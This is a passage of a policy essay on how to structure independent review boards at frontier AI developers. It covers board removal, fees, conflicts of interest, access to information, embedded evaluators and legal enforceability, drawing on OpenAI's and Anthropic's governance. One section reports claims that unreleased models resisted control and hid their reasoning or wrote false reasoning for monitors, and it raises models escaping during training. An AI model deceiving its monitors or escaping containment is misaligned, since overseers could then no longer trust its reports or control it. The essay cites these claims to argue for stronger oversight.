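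Four of the six directors voted against Altman: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. In public they said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned. Under the agreement that brought Altman back, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and D'Angelo kept his.

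Nobody had the power to dismiss these directors, but they left when they faced the prospect of overseeing a company with almost no staff. Listed causes for removal, long terms and an amendment lock would have made no difference, because they restrict what the company can do to a member but do not stop employees from leaving.

The directors' legal position still gave them some bargaining power. Altman returned as chief executive, but he did not immediately regain his board seat, and he accepted an outside investigation. D'Angelo stayed on the board, which provided some continuity. He now sits on the Safety and Security Committee, so at least one of its members has voted to remove Altman as chief executive.

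Publishing better reasons might have helped. Employees who heard only that Altman lacked candour had little to weigh against their loyalty to him and the value of their shares. A review board that blocked a model could show staff the test result behind its decision, even if it had to keep the details from the public. Perhaps nothing would have persuaded OpenAI's employees in 2023, though, and the directors may have had legal reasons for saying so little.

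The crisis is also an imperfect test of a safety vote because, as Stokel-Walker notes, an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and did not find that concerns about AI safety had prompted it. Safety work still suffered afterwards. According to Caputo, almost half of OpenAI's AI safety researchers left between the change of directors and October 2024.

### Who can remove Anthropic's directors

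According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) generally elects and removes four of the company's directors through a special class of shares, Class T stock. Under Delaware's default rule for classes of shares, the founders cannot use their majority of the general vote to remove those four without cause.

The trust has less control over one of its four seats. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, says the trust needs approval from the board's nominating committee to fill a "designated" seat or to remove that director without cause. If the committee refuses, the committee can put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees. This could matter a lot, because the trust's other three seats are one short of a majority.

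Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the directors, and so exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. This exemption allows an executive to help decide whether to challenge the trust's choice.

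Committee members and employees might use this power wisely. If the trustees tried to replace a good director with an unqualified friend, an employee vote could stop them. But OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive, which suggests that employees may not support outsiders in a dispute with management.

In 2026 an empty seat weakened the trust's position without any dispute. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that Jay Kreps, whose seat the trust fills, had resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and that the trust had not replaced him by October 7. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter in force before the company listed its shares, the chief executive broke ties. The board still had a vacancy in late October, according to 凤凰网.

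The trust apparently caused this problem itself by taking months to make an appointment. A review board could easily have the same problem, because few people have the right knowledge and no conflicting business interests. Its charter could name alternates for the outside members, or bar the board from voting to approve a release unless outsiders hold more than half of the filled seats.

### Who can remove or overrule the trustees

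Trustees choose other trustees by majority vote, after giving the board's nominating committee advance notice (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The committee can presumably object, but the trustees make the appointment. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed indefinitely. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, became a trustee in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). One of the five positions was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November.

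The trustees choose their own colleagues, which protects them from Anthropic's executives. But their short terms leave each trustee dependent on the others, who can replace an awkward colleague within a year without giving a reason. If three trustees came to trust management completely, they could easily replace a fourth who didn't. A single six-year term would give that trustee more time in office.

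It is harder to establish who can overrule the trustees as a group. The "kill switch" that Fried and Reiter describe would let a large enough majority of stockholders do so. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes a required supermajority that would grow over time. Longterm Wiki's machine-generated summary of an older charter gives 85% of the voting power as one of two alternative thresholds.

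Yet just before the listing, loops found nothing in Anthropic's charter that let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trust's own consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. The override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time. Companies do not usually have to publish such agreements, but the trustees' independence depends heavily on this one.

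Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the October filing that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust. Stokel-Walker described changes to the structure as very difficult because several parties would have to agree. These accounts may be compatible, since the filing created Class E stock for employees other than the founders, with votes on only a few matters, and changing the trust could well be one of them. The accounts do not establish the exact threshold or whether the old stockholder override survived the listing.

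The founders' new share has probably changed who could use such an override. Everyone else together holds 49.9% of the general vote, so outside investors could not reach a majority without the founders. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the offering, according to Zinner, but their shares carry no general votes. If the old 85% threshold still applied and counted general votes, the founders would need support from holders of about 70% of the ordinary voting shares.

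If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can now restrain the trustees are the founders and staff, whose decisions the trust exists to check. Employees might refuse to help the founders weaken the trust, since many also worry about AI risk. They would also know their shares could lose value if a long dispute with the trustees delayed an important model.

The trustees have little day-to-day power for anyone to overrule. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. But *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the trust as able to stop company decisions. That is true of certain risk reports, which company policy requires the trust to approve.

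KSL reports that once most of Anthropic's founders have gone and their special share no longer exists, the directors will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders could then remove them only for cause. This would protect a cautious director from angry investors. Unless the charter preserves the trust's present power to remove directors, it would also stop the trustees from removing a director they had chosen who kept voting to ignore a danger.

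## Members who are paid but hold no equity

A developer that cannot remove an outside member may still be able to influence her through money, so the usual precaution is to pay her a fee and give her no shares. By contrast, companies often pay directors in stock so that they share the stockholders' financial interests, as Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains. That makes sense when the directors' job is to raise the company's value, but a review board sometimes has to block a release that would raise it.

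Shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their finances hardly reflect the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Defenders of equity can reply that shareholders lose money in a catastrophe too, but the likely gain from a launch can outweigh that risk. Suppose Ingrid Solheim, the fictional microbiologist, owned $1 million of the developer's shares, and a launch had a 99% chance of raising their price by 5% and a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe that made them worthless. On average, she would still be about $40,000 richer if the board approved the launch.

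Unpaid service creates a different problem because the work takes so much time. If the board reviews six models a year and each review takes a member 60 hours, that is 360 hours, or nine full working weeks. A retired executive might do that unpaid, but Solheim already has a full-time job, so she would probably skim the test results or turn down the seat. At $200 an hour, her fee would be $72,000 a year.

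### What outsiders earn

The sums on record vary a great deal, partly because the bodies do such different work.

| Body | Fee | Link to the company's value |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Nothing at first, later £6,157 a year | None through the fee |
| Axon's ethics board | $5,000 a year plus $5,000 a meeting | None through the fee |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Reportedly six figures a year | None through the fee |
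| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Not established | None through the trust's shares |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Not established | The OpenAI Foundation owns about 26% of the business |

A member of Axon's board who attended four meetings in a year would have earned $25,000. Kate Klonick, a law professor who followed the creation of the Oversight Board, reported in The New Yorker in 2021 that its members received six-figure salaries for about 15 hours of work a week. Meta bars current and former employees, employees' spouses and "majority stakeholders" in the company from the Oversight Board. Under that wording, a member could own many Meta shares, although other rules may be stricter.

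In its registration statement, Anthropic describes the LTBT's trustees as "financially disinterested", and the special shares they vote have no economic rights. A trustee could fit that description and still receive a fee. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose what it pays each director, but the trustees are not directors, so the rules may not apply to them, though Anthropic could still disclose any fees voluntarily.

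When OpenAI created a for-profit partnership in 2019, it allowed only a minority of its directors to hold a stake in the partnership. Directors with a stake could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. In 2023 OpenAI said that its independent directors owned no equity. The 2025 restructuring replaced the partnership, so these statements may not apply to directors of the present company. The Foundation must report its own directors' pay in its annual tax return, which is public.

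### A charity that owns a quarter of the company

The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake gives even members of the SSC who hold no equity a reason to care about the company's value. OpenAI valued the stake at about $130 billion when it restructured in October 2025. If a blocked release had cut the company's value by 5%, the Foundation would have lost $6.5 billion on paper, about a quarter of the $25 billion it had promised to spend on health and on protection against the risks of AI. The Foundation would also receive more shares if the price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

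A conscientious director might find the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company harder to ignore than a few shares of her own, because she could tell herself that the money was for patients. The LTBT doesn't have this problem, since its shares pay nothing. The Foundation could reduce it by gradually selling shares and investing the money elsewhere. It appoints the company's directors through special rights, so it could probably sell a good part of the stake without losing control. Selling would mean giving up some future gains, which is a cost to a charity that believes it can spend them well.

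### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

A modest fee can also affect someone's judgement if the person under review decides whether to keep paying it. The best experiment on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many factories have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory traditionally chose and paid its own auditor, who had reason to fear losing the next contract over an honest report. Solheim would be in much the same position if the chief executive decided every year whether to renew her appointment.

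Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with a state pollution regulator on a two-year test at 473 factories. They picked 233 at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

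Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference wasn't just due to some firms being more honest than others. Factories in the new system cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (about a fifth of the usual spread between factories), and the worst polluters cut it most. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so it is hard to say how much the fee contributed and how much came from random assignment or the repeat measurements.

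A review board could easily copy the fixed fee and the common pool. Several developers could pay into one fund, perhaps run by the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the fund could pay every outside member at the same rate. Random assignment would be harder because so few people are qualified, but an outside institution could still draw four names by lot from a dozen candidates who had passed a conflict-of-interest check.

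The repeat measurements used in Gujarat suit the evaluation team's work better than the board's. An outside laboratory can rerun a test of how well a model helps with a dangerous experiment, but not the board's judgement that the risk is worth taking. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could close a factory, whereas a review board without a binding vote might not change much even if it told the truth.

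### Meta's prepaid trust

Meta has gone further than most companies in separating outsiders' pay from its own decisions, and an AI developer could copy the arrangement. Meta pays money into a trust, which funds the Oversight Board. Meta started with $130 million in 2019, which it expected to last about six years. The Board later announced a further $150 million, and said that Meta could not take the money back and that the trust could spend it only on the Board. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

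The members could therefore criticise Meta's retreat from fact-checking in 2025 without risking that year's salaries. But the trust had no power to make Meta refill it. In 2026 Platformer reported that Meta had cut the funding significantly, had signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and had told members it might pay nothing after that. Staff were expecting another round of layoffs. The cuts may be compatible with the 2024 promise if Meta had been paying more than the minimum. Platformer mentioned Meta's need to save money for AI infrastructure and did not link the cuts to any ruling.

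Meta then added $13 million in May 2026, according to Heise's *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*. At $30 million a year, that would last about five months. Together with other money, it is enough to fund the Oversight Board through 2028.

If Meta pays nothing more, the trust will have to find another customer or eventually close the Oversight Board. Platformer's sources described an option in which the trust would create a new body to do similar work for other platforms. But GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, relaying an Engadget report, says that Meta had so far declined to go ahead with the Oversight Board's plan to work with other companies. The members have years of protection at the start of a funding period but very little near the end, when anyone who wants the Oversight Board to survive has a reason to stay on good terms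 with Meta.

Yoshino and Lemos include irrevocable funding among the minimum conditions for an oversight body at an AI developer. A permanent endowment would meet that condition better than Meta's periodic payments. If a review board cost $5 million a year, including fees, a small staff and some outside tests, six years of funding would take $30 million. An endowment that paid out 4% a year would need $125 million and might never run out. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. A developer of that size could fund the endowment with less than a day's revenue.

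The endowment should not hold the developer's own shares, or the board's budget would fall whenever a delay hurt the share price. A developer might object that it would be paying for a bad board forever. Letting an outside body, such as a national academy, move the money to a replacement board could meet that objection.

An endowment protects the budget, but the chief executive could still control Solheim's income by deciding whether to renew her term or by setting her fee. A single non-renewable term would remove the renewal decision, and a third party could set her fee before she joined and raise it only with inflation. These two rules would hardly burden the developer, so a company that accepts an endowment but resists them probably wants to keep some influence over its reviewers.

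### Stakes in rivals, suppliers and customers

A member with no equity in the developer may still own part of another company that the board's votes affect. Reid Hoffman left OpenAI's board of directors in March 2023 to avoid conflicts with his investments in other AI companies. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was developing a rival chatbot. Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board, although his company Quora runs Poe, a service that offers models from OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI therefore supplies Quora and also competes with it in the market for chatbot apps.

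Shares in a rival could bias a member towards blocking a release, since the rival would gain from the delay. They would also tempt her to trade on what she knew. In 2024 a jury found Matthew Panuwat, a former manager at the drug company Medivation, liable for insider trading in another company's securities. After learning that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, he had bought options in Incyte, a similar company whose share price then rose. A review board member who knew that a developer's flagship model would be three months late could trade a rival's shares in the same way.

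Financial ties can be hard to assess. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with computing and owns part of it, so Google shares could bias a member of an Anthropic review board in either direction. Nearly everyone with a pension also owns a little of the large technology companies through funds. American ethics rules for federal officials sensibly exempt diversified funds and allow small direct holdings, generally up to $15,000 in a listed company. A developer could copy those limits and require new members to sell anything above them.

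Companies often ask only for disclosure, which is easier but may not help much. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough. Review board members have more to lose than laboratory volunteers, but the result is still a good reason to require more than disclosure.

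Recusal keeps a conflicted member out of the decision, but it can help management. In the earlier voting example, four outsiders and three employees have a 47% chance of blocking a dangerous model. If one outsider steps aside and a block still takes four votes, the chance falls to 21%, because her absence has the same effect as a vote for release. An outside alternate as likely to object as she is would bring it back to 47%. If no alternate were available, the board could treat a three-three tie as a block, which would raise the chance to 58%. A developer with a strict recusal rule therefore needs to decide in advance who replaces a recused member.

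### Jobs and grants afterwards

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, became a trustee of the LTBT in January 2026. In August he left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Anthropic pointed to his long career in government and law, and he is plainly qualified. There is no evidence that the prospect of the job affected his work as a trustee. But the trustees choose directors who oversee Anthropic's executives, and the company did not say when it began discussing the job with him. A rule against trustees taking jobs at Anthropic would have avoided the question of whether the prospect of one influenced him.

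There is evidence that future jobs can affect judgement. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia studied credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with those of other agencies for the same companies. Before moving, the analysts gave inflated ratings to their future employers, but not to the other companies they covered.

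Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission are a partial counterexample. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that those who later joined law firms defending companies against the Commission had generally been tougher, perhaps because toughness showed future employers their skill. The two results are consistent if people try to impress whoever might hire them. A law firm may want to hire a tough opponent, whereas a company awaiting a credit rating wants leniency. An AI developer with a model to launch looks more like the company awaiting a rating.

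Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting firm generally can't audit a company for a year if someone who worked on the company's audit becomes its chief executive or a senior finance officer. A developer could adopt a similar waiting period by promising not to hire or pay former review board members for two years. California law voids most contracts that keep people from taking a job, so the rule should probably bind the developer instead of the member, with a large payment to the board's endowment if the developer breaks it. Some good candidates would still refuse to serve, because only a few companies employ people to work on the most advanced models. A single term or an independently set fee would deter fewer of them.

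Grants to a member's employer raise the same problem. Two of the LTBT's trustees run nonprofits. Neil Buddy Shah leads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine leads the Center for a New American Security. Kahn reports that Anthropic will put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund, which will donate to philanthropic organisations. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, those shares would be worth about $48 billion. Nothing suggests that either nonprofit has asked for any of this money, and both men could serve honestly while hoping that their organisations might one day qualify for a grant.

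Barring grants to members' employers would remove the temptation, but it could deprive a health charity's patients of substantial help because of one person's part-time role. For a fund this large, it would be better for a separate body to award the grants without consulting the developer. For a small arrangement such as Solheim's free computing, a ban is simpler. Her university could pay for the computing while she served, or she could wait to join the board until the agreement ended.

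### Time and effort

Paying members does not by itself give them time for the work. In October 2026, two of the LTBT's four trustees were chief executives elsewhere, and a third, Chris Stubbs, was a Harvard professor. That may be fine for trustees whose main task is to choose directors. But members of a review board who have to read hundreds of pages before each launch would need to give up other work, and the developer should put the expected hours in their contracts. The board also needs spare hours for emergencies. If Solheim has promised 30 hours a month and a dangerous test result arrives on the 28th, she may have already used them all.

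A fixed fee does not reward care either. Solheim earns the same whether she studies the test results or reads only the summary, and whether she resists the chief executive or gives in. Fried and Reiter regard this lack of incentives as part of the standard case against mission guardians. A bonus for every blocked model would be no better, because it would give her a financial reason to see danger where there is none.

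A partial answer comes from the second year of the Gujarat experiment. Before an outside laboratory retested a safeguard, each member could predict how often it would fail, and the endowment could pay a bonus for accuracy. This would encourage members to learn how the tests work without rewarding them for voting one way or the other. It would also encourage them to focus on whatever is easiest to measure, so the bonus should be small. Publishing each member's reasons, once they no longer reveal anything dangerous, might motivate members more. A scientist can care more about her reputation among colleagues than about a few thousand dollars, and a member who had asked the right question would get the credit.

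### Colleagues with shares

The outsiders on a seven-member board would still sit with three employees, who would probably own shares. An employee with $4 million in stock would lose $200,000 if a delay cut the price by 5%, almost three times Solheim's yearly fee. The employee might still vote honestly, but Solheim would know that asking for a delay meant asking a colleague she saw every month to accept that loss.

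The pressure also comes from staff outside the board. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Employees then signed a letter threatening to leave. Nobody can say how many signed because of the money and how many out of loyalty or anger at the directors' silence, but the directors faced the same threat whatever the motives.

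A developer could pay the three employees on its review board in cash while they served, and exchange their existing shares for a diversified fund. These employees would want compensation for the gains they might miss, which could be expensive at a fast-growing company. Doing the same for thousands of other employees would be unrealistic, but the developer could avoid scheduling a sale of employee shares during the weeks when the board was deciding on a flagship model.

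## What information and legal force a vote needs

A review board can have four outside members whom nobody can dismiss or bribe and still decide very little. Management may withhold an important test result, call a vote only after staff have used the model for three months, or release the model regardless of the vote. In late 2022, OpenAI's directors and a safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft faced versions of all three problems.

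### What OpenAI's directors were not told

Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, gave her account on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024. She said the directors had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. She also said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. According to Toner, he had on several occasions given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked.

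Bret Taylor, by then chair of OpenAI's board, replied that the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. He pointed to the independent review, which had not found that safety concerns prompted the dismissal. In The Economist, he and another new director, Larry Summers, rejected her claims and wrote that they had found Altman highly forthcoming. They described ChatGPT as a research project that ran on a model already available for more than eight months. OpenAI has said that Altman held the fund only temporarily and had no financial interest in it.

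Toner has a reason to defend her vote, and Taylor and Summers have a reason to defend the chief executive they kept. But Taylor and Summers did not claim that the old directors had known about the launch. Their point about the older model is fair, and it shows a gap that a review board could also have. If the board can review only new models, it gets no vote when the company puts an old model into a product that reaches 100 million people.

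The Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body, was closer to a review board. The companies needed its approval to release their most capable models. Its members came from the two companies, so it had no outside majority. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the board had approved it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that they had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

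Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the India test by chance, from an employee who stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting. She also reported that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three disputed additions to GPT-4. Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. A review board should have the right to see such records without asking the chief executive.

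### Where members can get their information

A briefing from management takes little time or effort, but it can mislead without containing a false statement. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The evaluator METR, which read the private version, calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. A board member who had read only the public version would have thought the company was further below a factor of 2, and more certain of its estimate, than it was.

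Briefings can also contain mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of a catastrophe from automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR thought the survey was too small and too crudely worded to show much, and found the report's evidence inadequate. It still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had appeared since the model's release. A board that trusted the report would have voted correctly for a bad reason, and could not rely on the same reasoning to judge a more capable model.

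Talking directly to the evaluation team would help board members hear doubts that get left out as findings move up through the company. The evaluators answer to the chief executive, so they will be more candid if their managers are absent and never learn who said what. The board could also require the head of the team to attach any staff disagreements to the write-up.

Board members who do not know what to ask rely on whistleblowers to tell them about problems. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to raise concerns. Each quarter, the company must pass these reports to its officers and directors. The law does not require it to share them with a review board, though it could easily do so. Even directors can feel exposed when they raise concerns. Ilya Sutskever later testified that he sent his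 52-page memo about Altman to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak.

The board's own experts can look at raw test records instead of waiting for someone to object. DeepMind Health's reviewers had the right to do this and used it well. But a consultant who visits for two weeks is slow to learn how an AI company works.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has promised to solve that problem by giving outside evaluators permanent access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment on September 12, 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would check safety practices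 and report incidents.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that evaluators should own no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic worked first with METR and is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. A partner in a venture of that size could hardly count as an outside member of a review board. The announcement also says that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

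METR's experience so far is mixed. Brinsa reports that METR's access exceeded its expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests and METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. METR could publish its main conclusions, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this removal and did so. Redaction is not always this extensive. It removed little of importance from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

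OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of four organisations but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Apollo Research, for instance, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, but it may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

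These limits apply to what evaluators tell the public. A review board whose members have signed confidentiality agreements could read everything Anthropic removed from METR's report, and commercial secrecy would be a poor excuse for withholding it. If a developer has both outside evaluators and a board, both would be much more useful to it if the evaluators briefed the board directly. The evaluators know the evidence but cannot stop anything on their own, and a binding board vote would be one of the tools they lack. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", including a duty to fix what they find.

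The company can still end the evaluators' access because the commitment is voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to write embedded evaluators into law. If it does, the board would have at least one source of information that management could not cut off.

### Models that do their work before release

A vote held just before public release would miss other dangers besides the Hugging Face attack. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who said that both companies held unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. If they are right, even an honest briefing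 from management could be wrong.

Staff at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their most advanced models and keep them for internal use. If a developer did that, a board that votes only on releases would have no vote on the most dangerous models, even though the company would be running them every day. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

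Internal use matters partly because the models help to build their successors. METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or three times the old one. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. At double the old rate, a board that meets every three months misses as much progress between meetings as it would previously have missed in six months.

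Outside review has been slow by comparison. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assessed Anthropic's models as of July 15 but came out 113 days later, on November 5. The review agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

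Staff have to use a model to find out whether it is dangerous, so a developer could let a small team test it in isolation and require a vote before most employees get access. METR treated the date of that wider access as important in its analysis, and a company can hardly overlook it. Even this vote would come too late for a model that escapes during training, so the board should also approve the containment plan before a large training run begins. The board could set conditions, such as no internet access, rather than approve every experiment, and meet again only if staff wanted to change the conditions or an alarm went off.

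### How many hours the work takes

Voting three times per model instead of once means more work for board members who have other jobs. Anthropic's releases give a rough idea of how much. By late October 2026, it had released at least five large models that year: Claude Opus 4.6, which METR reviewed, and Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Fable, which Mowshowitz mentions. The public safety report for Opus 4.6 is a little over 200 pages long.

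The estimate below assumes that the other four reports are as long, that each has 400 pages of supporting evidence worth reading, and that a careful reader takes four minutes a page. The meeting hours, the length of the risk reports and the number of unreleased models are guesses.

| Work for one member | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | 5 models, 200 pages each | 67 |
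| Underlying evidence | 5 models, 400 pages each | 133 |
| Meetings and written reasons | 20 hours per model | 100 |
| Company-wide risk reports | 3 a year, 100 pages and 8 hours of discussion each | 44 |
| Votes on training and internal use | 20 more hours per model | 100 |
| Models the company never releases | 2 a year, 60 hours each | 120 |
| Total | | 564 |

The first four rows add up to 344 hours. Ingrid Solheim, the fictional microbiologist who promised her board 30 hours a month, could just manage that. With the last two rows, she would need 47 hours a month, or about 12 hours a week over 47 working weeks, still less than the 15 hours a week that members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly work. But if each page took her eight minutes, the total would be about 860 hours, close to a half-time job.

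Investigating also takes more time than reading. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's team at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. At 40 hours a week, that comes to 1,100 hours on a single question, three times what Solheim promised for the whole year. No part-time member can do this, so members need a few full-time staff of their own to read the raw records. If each member also leads on one subject, nobody has to read all the evidence on every subject.

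The developer also controls when the board receives the documents. If Solheim gets 600 pages on a Thursday and the vote is on Monday, she would have to read ten hours a day to finish by Sunday night, and she would not yet have discussed any of it. The charter could start the review period only when the documents are complete, and three weeks would be a reasonable minimum for a flagship model.

### What a court would enforce

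A well-informed vote has little effect if the company can ignore it, as Axon did when it announced its drones for schools against its ethics board's advice. A company can give a vote legal force in several ways, which differ mainly in who could sue to enforce it.

| Form | Who could go to court | What they could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nobody, to enforce the advice itself | Nothing |
| Contract | The board, if it is a legal entity, or the members who signed | Usually damages, sometimes an order to comply |
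| Special shares | Whoever holds the shares, such as a trust | An order to respect the rights attached to the shares |
| Power in the company's charter | Stockholders, and perhaps the members | An order stopping an act that breaks the charter |

State law can give a board's advice some force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promised in its framework not to release any model against the board's advice, and then broke that promise, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, about as much as Anthropic's revenue for eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The developer could also remove the promise from its framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

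A contract is weaker than it looks because a court will normally make a developer that breaks one pay for the other side's loss, and Solheim loses nothing measurable when the company releases a model she voted to block. The contract should therefore state that money would be an inadequate remedy and that the board may ask a court for an order stopping the release. Delaware courts often respect such clauses but do not have to. Regulators can also be parties to these agreements. The power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee to halt a release is part of an agreement with California's attorney general, who has more money for a lawsuit than an individual board member and would be harder to ignore.

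Under Delaware law, directors are responsible for running the company, and a contract may not take too much of that authority from them. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis* (2024), the Court of Chancery struck down an agreement that required a founder's approval for a long list of decisions. The state's supreme court later reversed the ruling because the challenge had come too late. By then the legislature had passed section 122(18) of the General Corporation Law, which allows companies to make such agreements with current or future stockholders. Outside members of a review board who hold no equity are not stockholders, so the section would not cover a contract with them. A trust could solve this by holding a single share with no claim on profits and signing the contract on the review board's behalf.

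The share could also carry the veto itself. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or closing plants early. That September, U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the government objected. The government has many other ways to pressure a steelmaker, so a trust could not expect a company to comply so quickly. But the case shows that a large company can operate while an outsider holds a veto over specific decisions.

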